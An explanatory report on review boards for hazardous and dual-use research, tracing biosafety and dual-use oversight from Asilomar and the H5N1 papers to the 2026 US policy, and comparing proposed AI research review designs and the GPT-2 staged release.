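# Review boards for hazardous and dual-use AI research

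## What do research review boards do, and what do they leave out?

A review board for hazardous AI research would be a committee that examines a risky project before it starts, or the finished work before its paper, code or model goes public. Several researchers have proposed one, including Sara Jordan, who has drawn up a design. They are concerned about dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but whose results could also cause serious harm.

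Medicine and biology have had review boards for about fifty years, and three kinds serve as models. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews experiments with recombinant DNA and hazardous biological agents by level of risk. Dual-use review is newer, has changed form several times, and examines what other people could do with the results. In the United States, all three are enforced mainly through federal research funding.

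### Institutional review boards

American IRBs work under the Common Rule, a regulation on human subjects that about twenty federal agencies share. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the members must find that a study exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk, and that its remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. The researchers must choose subjects fairly and obtain and document informed consent, unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for safety and protect privacy.

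University officials may not approve a study that the IRB has not approved, though they may reject one that it has. The board can suspend a study that departs from its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. A single experienced member may approve a low-risk study, but refusing one requires the full review procedure. The institution gives the federal agency concerned a written assurance of compliance, which must designate an IRB and list its members, according to Health Information & the Law.

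An ordinary IRB does not review dual-use risk because, under its approval criteria, members may not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh risks against benefits. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy. The Justice Department's version of the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition, contains the same instruction. If a study asked volunteers to plan a mock attack with a chatbot's help, the IRB would review their consent, their privacy and any distress the task might cause them, but not whether the published results would help a real attacker.

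There is a case for excluding distant consequences. A board that could weigh them could also block a study because its members disliked where the findings might lead, and IRB members have no special skill in forecasting misuse. But because of the exclusion, sending hazardous AI research to existing IRBs would accomplish little unless the rule changed. Much of that research also has no human subjects, so it would not reach an IRB.

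### Biosafety committees

The biosafety committee traces back to July 1974, when Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until the hazards were better understood. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned that principle into guidelines in 1976.

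The guidelines sort experiments by how much permission they need. In outline, the ladder runs like this:

| Kind of experiment | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Exempt work, such as recombinant DNA outside any cell or organism | No committee review under the guidelines |
| Other low-risk work | Notice to the IBC when the experiment starts |
| Most work with agents that cause human disease | IBC approval before the start |
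| Gene transfer into human participants | IBC approval before anyone enrols, besides the IRB's |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | Approval from the IBC and from NIH |
| Giving a microbe drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could compromise disease control | Approval from the IBC and from the NIH director |

An IBC has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Most decisions are made locally, and only a small class of experiments goes to the national level. Compliance is a condition of NIH grants. In a comparison of its current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) states that an institution must register its committee, update the registration every year, and report significant accidents and violations within thirty days. It must report exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately.

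The committee mainly considers whether the laboratory can contain the organism, which is a separate question from whether the paper should be written. A laboratory with excellent containment can satisfy its IBC and then publish a method that a careless or hostile group elsewhere could follow. Coverage is also uneven. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where rules imposed only as a condition of federal funding may not apply.

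NIH is rewriting these rules. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them from recombinant work to biohazards generally, including natural disease-causing microbes and toxins. They would also cover research funded by others at any institution that receives NIH funding. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The 1976 guidelines, which have been amended many times, stay in force until NIH adopts a final text.

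### Dual-use review and the H5N1 papers

In 2001 researchers made a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity, and the published technique raised the fear that someone might do the same to smallpox. Neither an IRB nor an IBC had the job of asking about that. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took up the problem in a 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It named seven "experiments of concern" that deserved review before they started or before publication. These were experiments that would:

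- make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of hosts it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The report proposed that the existing biosafety committees screen for such experiments and that a national board advise on hard cases. The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and it first met in June 2005. According to its charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields including virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board only gives advice and cannot stop an experiment or a paper. The charter puts the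 board's running costs at $147,127 a year and its staff needs at a fifth of one post.

The NSABB faced its hardest test in 2011. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but hardly spread from person to person, and the teams wanted to learn which mutations might change that. They had finished the experiments and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* by the time the government asked the board for advice.

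In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which in the end lasted about a year. The following month a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

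The NSABB met again at the end of March to review revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions had made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, and officials had briefed the board on how knowledge of the mutations could help disease surveillance. The government had also found no workable way to share the withheld methods only with people who needed them, so the choice was between full publication and none. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH afterwards that the meeting's agenda had favoured the outcome. Both papers came out in full in 2012.

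The scientific value of the two studies is still disputed. *High Risk Research* (2026), a literature review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found sources that valued the studies for identifying mutations to watch for. Other sources objected that such work had not led directly to any vaccine or drug. The eight experts the auditors interviewed split evenly on whether research of this type had helped produce countermeasures. Still, the case shows that review at the manuscript stage came too late to affect whether the modified viruses were made, and left the board with poor options for handling the information.

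### From lists of agents to a funding ban

The US government responded by moving review earlier. Under a March 2012 policy, federal agencies had to look for "dual use research of concern" (DURC) in the work they funded, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious and widespread harm. The policy covered seven types of experiment on fifteen named agents and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities the same task.

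In October 2014, after the flu dispute and a run of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House also paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH institute concerned sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2017 framework allowed such work to resume after the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave each proposal a special review. HHS was the only department to set up such a review.

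By the usual count, the HHS committee reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. Dangerous proposals may be rare, or the officials who decide what to refer may read the definition narrowly, and outsiders have had trouble telling which. For example, NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered a project that inserted spike proteins from several bat coronaviruses into another one. Critics thought both should have applied. GAO found that HHS shares figures on higher-risk projects with other parts of government but not more widely. An earlier GAO recommendation, that HHS standardise the terms for deciding which proposals need review, was still open in December 2025.

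A 2024 policy merged the DURC rules with the 2017 framework and was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. In June, NIH suspended funding for projects it had identified as possibly involving such research.

The United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026 with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy drops the list of named agents and starts from seven outcomes:

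1. making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
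7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first five cover everything on the 2004 list except weaponisation, but the consequences are much harsher. If research with a biological agent seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of these outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society, federal agencies cannot fund it. Review is for the next tier down, "potential" gain-of-function work, where experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of such an outcome.

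For a proposal in that band, the lead scientist first declares in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it may, the scientist assesses the risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a local body of at least five members with relevant life-science expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency wants to go ahead, the scientist and the entity prepare a full assessment and a plan to avoid the forbidden outcomes. A single independent third-party body, which serves the whole government, reviews both documents. It aims to finish within 90 days and sends its recommendation to the agency. After an award, the local entity checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

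The drafters also addressed the referral problem, at least on paper. Under the 2017 framework, it was hard for outsiders to know what officials had failed to refer. The national body may randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their project is not of concern, but it is not required to audit any. The penalties are heavier. An institution or scientist can lose current federal funding and, for up to five years, eligibility for new life-science funding.

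These requirements depend on federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also screen their privately funded projects and report the worrying ones every year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent review, and the drafters note that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about the US policy on high-risk life sciences research, including those who wanted stricter rules. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes it as a single clear standard that replaces several complex ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter oversight, expects so much uncertainty in practice that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a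 report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In the same report, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall predicts that the policy will discourage research on all infectious diseases. The complaint about breadth has some support, since about half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

### What is in force now

Accounts of the policy's deadlines differ because the text is inconsistent. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while the implementation section gives them 120. Under the implementation section, the national review body was due by 18 October 2026 and agency guidance by 17 November, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities. The text is also unclear about which institutions need a review entity. One passage requires it of those whose research has gain-of-function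 potential, and another requires it of all that receive federal life-science funding.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 28 July notice, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The general suspension is to end once agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. In late November, after the 120 days had run out, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the hold in place and no NIH guidance under the policy. The ban and the 2025 pause are in force, but the case-by-case review that should decide which projects are allowed has not visibly begun.

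### Purely computational research

The most important part of the policy for AI is that its ban does not cover purely computational research, whether scientists are building models and software or using them to design new biological agents. The one exception is work with an "entity of concern", broadly a listed foreign country, institution or person. Once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory, the policy applies in full, even if the agent was designed on a computer. A team could therefore use federal money to train a model that designs more transmissible viruses, and would face the ban or the review only when it asked for money to build one.

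The exemption is from the prohibition, not necessarily from all scrutiny. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, and scientists must check every proposal for federal life-science funding against the definitions. A federally funded modeller would apparently still have to sign the declaration, but the policy sets out no review of the model, its training data or its release. Instead, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives this group no power to approve or refuse anything, although Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body.

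Under the 2024 policy, the government asked the NSABB to work out how to assess computational models that could help design a dangerous pathogen, how to test whether AI models can assist with specific dual-use tasks, and how to decide whether to release models and datasets. NIH lists this as the board's current work. It also lists five voting members and no meetings since November 2024.

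## How would a review board for AI research work?

Three designs for an AI review board differ most in where the board gets its power. Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration, would set up local committees under federal regulation. Stanford University has run a panel since 2020, and researchers must satisfy it before they receive certain grants. The computer scientist Percy Liang and colleagues proposed a board that would advise AI developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models.

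### Jordan's committee: review by level of risk

By 2019 many writers had called for ethical review of AI research, but few had worked out how to design the reviewing body. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) borrowed from IRBs and from the committees that oversee animal experiments. She thought the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), with its graded levels of review, was the best model because it also deals with poorly understood hazards.

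Her local committee would judge the risks that specific projects pose to people, animals, the environment and national security. It would not assess the research methods or the value of AI research in general, and it would not review basic research with only a hypothetical link to AI.

The level of review depends mainly on a project's risk group. Jordan defines four groups by how badly a system could interfere with human decision-making and welfare, or with animals, and by whether a remedy is available. She gives a parallel scale for autonomous systems such as robots and vehicles.

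| Risk group | Possible interference | AI example | Autonomous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to the player's predicted performance | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Autocorrect that erodes users' own writing ability | A car that drives itself but sometimes needs the driver (Level 3) |
| 3 | Significant, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | A machine that forms emotional bonds, as in the film *A.I.* | A car that does not rely on a human driver (Level 4) |
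| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A self-replicating superintelligence beyond human control | A fully autonomous humanoid robot |

The group and the setting together place a project on a ladder much like the one for recombinant DNA:

- **Exempt:** classroom demonstrations on isolated systems, or buying a commercial AI product to study it.
- **Notice to the committee before the start:** Group 1 work, including some reverse engineering of existing systems in a laboratory or course.
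- **Committee approval before the start:** Group 2 proof-of-concept tests that involve no people or animals.
- **Approval from the committee and the IRB or animal committee, with federal advice:** pilot studies with volunteers in Groups 2 and 3.
- **Local review with federal advice on containment:** Group 3 work in the open, such as putting a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network.
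- **Local and federal review:** Groups 3 and 4, including deployment of a system without a dependable off-switch.

Jordan wanted fixed categories because IRBs can make very different demands of researchers when the rules don't define risk clearly. Her own ladder still allows some inconsistency, because Group 3 work appears on three of its rungs.

A committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member from outside the institution. Researchers would submit a form describing the team, the system, its expected risks and benefits, its network access and security, any industry ties, and how they plan to share the results. They would also make a dual-use declaration or give an assurance about import and export rules.

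The declaration adapts biology's policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). Jordan says dual-use review should be triggered by work such as systems for watching or constraining people, tools that could make existing weapons more capable, and devices that alter soldiers' mental readiness. She would prefer such cases to go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise. The precedent is NIH's national committee on recombinant DNA, which used to hold public hearings on individual projects of special concern. In April 2019, before Jordan wrote, NIH replaced it with a body for broader discussion.

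Jordan's committees would have powers similar to those of existing boards, which can withhold approval. She does not set out a procedure for refusing a project or a route of appeal.

Jordan lists the lack of an appeal among the known hazards of review boards, along with too few resources and too little authority to investigate or enforce. These failings frustrate researchers, tempt some to evade the rules and bring charges of unfairness. Rigid procedures take time and money, limit researchers' freedom and can put well-meaning institutions in breach over a minor lapse. Attempts to get round the rules have led to politicised boards, stacked memberships and capture by powerful interests. A board attached to a weak agency may be unable to enforce anything. She also leaves open whether the researcher, the board or the official who signed for the institution should answer for the harm if an approved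 project goes wrong.

### Stanford's review: a condition of funding

Stanford enforces its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) through grant funding, so the review needs no new law. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, will not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford never reaches the institutional review board (IRB), while most researchers need money. Reviewing projects at this stage also means that teams can change their plans before they collect data or build a model.

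Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. In it, they describe each risk to society, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific feature of their project that applies the principle. The organisers added the principle and the commitment after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

HAI first picks the proposals it would like to fund, and only those go to the panel. The panel's members come from fields ranging from computer science to anthropology. At least two of them read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must respond. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics &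 Society Review*.

If the team cannot reduce a serious risk enough, the panel can, as a last resort, recommend against funding. HAI makes the final decision. The programme's guide for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, refers any deadlock between researchers and panel to HAI's executive leadership. If refused, the team would lose its HAI grant, but the process does not stop it from doing the work with other money.

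#### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small seed grants. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

In their statements for the 35 seed projects, applicants most often raised the risk of unrepresentative data, in 18 projects, and raised dual use in ten. The panel most often commented on harm to particular social groups, in 11 projects, and raised dual use in eight. For 26 of the 35 projects, reviewers identified at least one issue that the applicants had missed.

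Spotting a possible misuse did not always lead to a firm safeguard. One team planned to build models to interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for mass surveillance. The researchers argued that such governments could already collect the data they needed, and promised to focus on sustainability. Panel members replied that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but they approved the project without requiring an answer. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific protections and eventually accepted privacy features and the team's promise to explain the importance of those features in every paper.

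Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects and received responses from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all said they would submit to it again. But 37% of those whose projects had passed without further discussion would do so only if required. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which is wide because the sample is small.

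Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name a concrete change, and two of those described major ones. One engineering team reorganised its main research question around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their projects later, and five saw no effect on their design.

These answers show that researchers found the process tolerable and that some changed their plans, but not that the review made any project safer. The organisers had no measure of researchers' attitudes before the review, and some applicants had chosen the grant programme partly because it included the review. Researchers from twelve projects did not respond. The panel had also supported every project in the survey, so the answers include no accounts of being refused.

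#### How the programme has developed

In a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers by November 2024, covering more than $67 million in research funding. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%. The misuse figure is well above the first-year figures for dual use, although the organisers may have counted differently.

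In one of these projects, the researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists. They concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel for help.

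David Magnus, one of the panel's chairs, says in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers who asked how to prevent misuse "had no idea of what to do". In response, he and colleagues published a framework for biomedical AI in November 2024. It recommends restricting access to models, checking the underlying data and having procedures for halting a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. The panel had found the problem at the right stage, before the work began, but good review also required technical safeguards that neither the panel nor the researchers knew how to choose.

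By 2023 the panel was receiving one-off requests to review projects outside HAI, The Stanford Daily reported. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), from Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, described the process as a model for several unnamed major technology companies and listed the European Commission's ethics service among the bodies studying it. The organisers have urged the NSF to ask applicants about potential harm to society as well as the benefits they must already describe.

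HAI still requires the review. Its call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, also lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. This could give them more influence than in the first year, when the panel saw only projects that HAI had already picked. The grants are modest, at up to $75,000 per project for one year. In the round announced in April 2026, 272 teams applied and 29 won grants, according to HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026).

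### The foundation models review board: access to a developer's model

Some research requires access to a company's model as well as funding. In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. At the time, Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI let the public use its models only through an online interface, and Google published papers about its largest models but did not release the models.

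Liang and colleagues thought it was a mistake for each developer to decide alone. One careless release could harm everyone, while too little access would prevent outsiders from finding a model's flaws. Their board would therefore try to widen access for researchers as well as manage its risks. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most important.
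2. A researcher submits a proposal stating the goals, the access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and may question the researcher.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer decides whether to approve, reject or defer the project.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

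Proposals would be two or three pages long. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge each project's scientific merit, importance and plan for avoiding harm. They could also negotiate the type of access. A researcher who asked for a model's weights (the learned numbers that let someone run and alter it) might instead get access through an online interface, which the developer can monitor and cut off. Over time, decisions in individual cases would build shared norms.

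The developer could overrule the board, but the research community would know that it had, and this publicity would be the only pressure on a developer that ignored the advice. Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to change developers' minds in some cases. They wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, because the public would not trust a board that developers dominated, and a board without developers might achieve little. A rejected researcher would have no formal appeal but could apply to another developer. The plan asks researchers who apply to more than one developer to link their proposals so that reviewers can coordinate.

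The board would review only requests from outside researchers, not a developer's decision to train a model or to offer it to the public in a product.

### One project under the three designs

Suppose a university team wants to train an AI agent to find software flaws so that programmers can fix them, and plans to release the agent's weights. Attackers could use it to find flaws to exploit. The project has no human subjects, so it would not need an IRB's approval.

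Jordan's committee would see the project before training began, but the project does not clearly fit any one of her risk groups. The agent does not interfere with anyone's decision-making, and it threatens nobody's welfare while only the team uses it, which suggests Group 1, where the team would just notify the committee. If members considered what attackers might do with it to a hospital's computers, they could choose Group 2 because timely repairs would limit the damage. They could also choose Group 3, which would mean federal review, because the harm might be significant and defences against misuse would have to develop alongside the agent.

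The dual-use declaration offers a clearer route. A flaw-finding agent could plausibly count as a tool that makes existing weapons more capable, at least if the committee counts cyberweapons as weapons. Jordan would prefer to send such work to the federal committee. The form would also alert reviewers to the planned release, since it covers network access, security and the sharing of results. They could ask the team to test the agent only on isolated machines and to keep the weights private. The committee could presumably stop the project by refusing approval if approval were required, but the team could go ahead if the project needed only a notice.

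Stanford's panel would see the project only if the team worked at Stanford and applied for a participating grant, and only after the funder had decided it liked the proposal. The team would have to name the risk of misuse and commit to a specific safeguard. The toxicity project suggests that the panel would press for more than a statement of intended use. Monitoring, which the chemists offered, would not work here, because anyone with the weights can run the agent privately. The panel might instead ask the team to share the agent only with vetted defenders or to release a less capable version. It could recommend that HAI withhold the grant but could not forbid the training or the release.

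The foundation models review board would see the project only if the team asked a participating developer for access to a model to build the agent on. Reviewers would ask why the team needed that model, what kind of access would be enough and how the team would prevent misuse. They might suggest access through an online interface, which would let the team study how well the model finds flaws without giving it weights to publish. The developer could block this version of the project by refusing access, even if the board had recommended approval. The board would have no role if the team trained its own model or started from one whose weights were already public.

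A team with its own funding and a freely available model would therefore avoid both the Stanford panel and the foundation models board. Its first outside reviewers might be at a security conference, after it had trained the agent and perhaps released it. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) compares the 2026 ethics rules of six such conferences. All six can reject a paper that breaks their rules, but none requires every paper to discuss dual use.

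## Should risky AI results be reviewed before they are published?

AI researchers began to argue seriously about this in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. GPT-2, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

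OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker first and the public later. The developers knew that other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but they hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do. In May they adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between.

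| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released (number of weights) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs and began sharing the larger versions with selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

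Some accounts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which were OpenAI's original counts.

### What OpenAI learned between releases

Researchers at Cornell University tested how believable GPT-2's text was. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Cornell team later asked people to score text from three versions of the model out of 10 for credibility. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

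A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

OpenAI also watched for real misuse. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes people discussing misuse on public forums, but no case of anyone carrying it out. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion died down after the initial publicity. This kind of monitoring would probably miss a government or a well-funded group, which has no reason to discuss its plans in public.

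The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the developers thought was too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August they had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The difference matters because people write most text. If a website received 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with 95% accuracy on both kinds would catch 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag about ten.

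### The replication, and what the delay achieved

Within days of the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model. They and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before, and that the computing, which Google supplied through a research programme, would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard text collections they tried. They argued that many other people could do the same, so withholding GPT-2 gave little protection.

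The replication was easy partly because other researchers had shared their work. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and barely changed its settings. They also used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its smaller models. They had to rebuild the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and they then published the collection. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

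By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-sized copy. But a single team's release was enough to end the delay, about six months after the announcement. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* described it as the largest language model yet made public. By November, OpenAI was continuing its staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of one.

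Nobody can tell from this history whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was of little use to propagandists, or that they used it quietly. There was no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything at once. The delay did give outside researchers time to test the larger models before the public had them, and their results influenced OpenAI's later decisions. Opinion at the time was mixed. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

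Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI chose its own partners and timetable, with no outside board. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a developer would shut them out for publishing unflattering results. The foundation models review board proposed the following year would have had a similar but only advisory role.

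### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A paper can show both attackers what to do and defenders what to prepare for. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more.

The first factor on the attackers' side is whether they would get the knowledge anyway. Publication adds little if they would discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often also argue, as the Brown students did, that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument because nobody would ever hold anything back if every team relied on it. They think researchers should instead consider what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

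Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. They need to notice and understand the research, and they may need money, equipment or further skills that the paper doesn't supply. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A new idea mainly helps experts who had not thought of it, code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a description of a detector can show how to evade it.

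Defenders benefit from a publication only if it gives them something they lacked. A warning is redundant if the danger is already obvious. It is more useful if it draws more people to work on a solution, but an effective solution has to exist. Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, while others are essential to how a system works. Defenders also have to spread the solution, which is easy if one company can update a website and hard if millions of people must change their behaviour.

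Shevlane and Dafoe used these factors to explain why the habits of computer security may suit AI badly:

| | A flaw in common software | AI that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often, because new flaws are fairly easy to find | Some governments might, but many wrongdoers lack the skill or computing power |
| Could they use it? | Easily, once someone shares working attack code | More easily with the weights than with only a paper |
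| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often only a partial one, such as detection |
| Can defenders spread it? | Yes, often by automatic update | Slowly, if people or institutions have to change their habits |

People's habit of recognising one another by voice is an example of a weakness that is hard to fix. Criminals have exploited it by using AI to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, but the habit is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes mistake real voices for fake ones.

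Computer security is also unusual among fields that handle dangerous knowledge, because its flaws are often easier to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, since publishing a uranium centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

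Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They had no measurements of how often this happens. Their framework also leaves out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI companies, which could justify publishing research that helps attackers on balance.

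### The case for openness

Grover's developers built a generator of fake news so that they could learn to detect it. One of them, Rowan Zellers, defended the model's release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). Zellers thought that the models of the time were not good enough to do much damage, because propagandists need text that stays on message and would still have to do a lot of work by hand. He also argued that withholding the weights would not stop a serious adversary, who could build something bigger, since the largest version of Grover cost only $35,000 to train.

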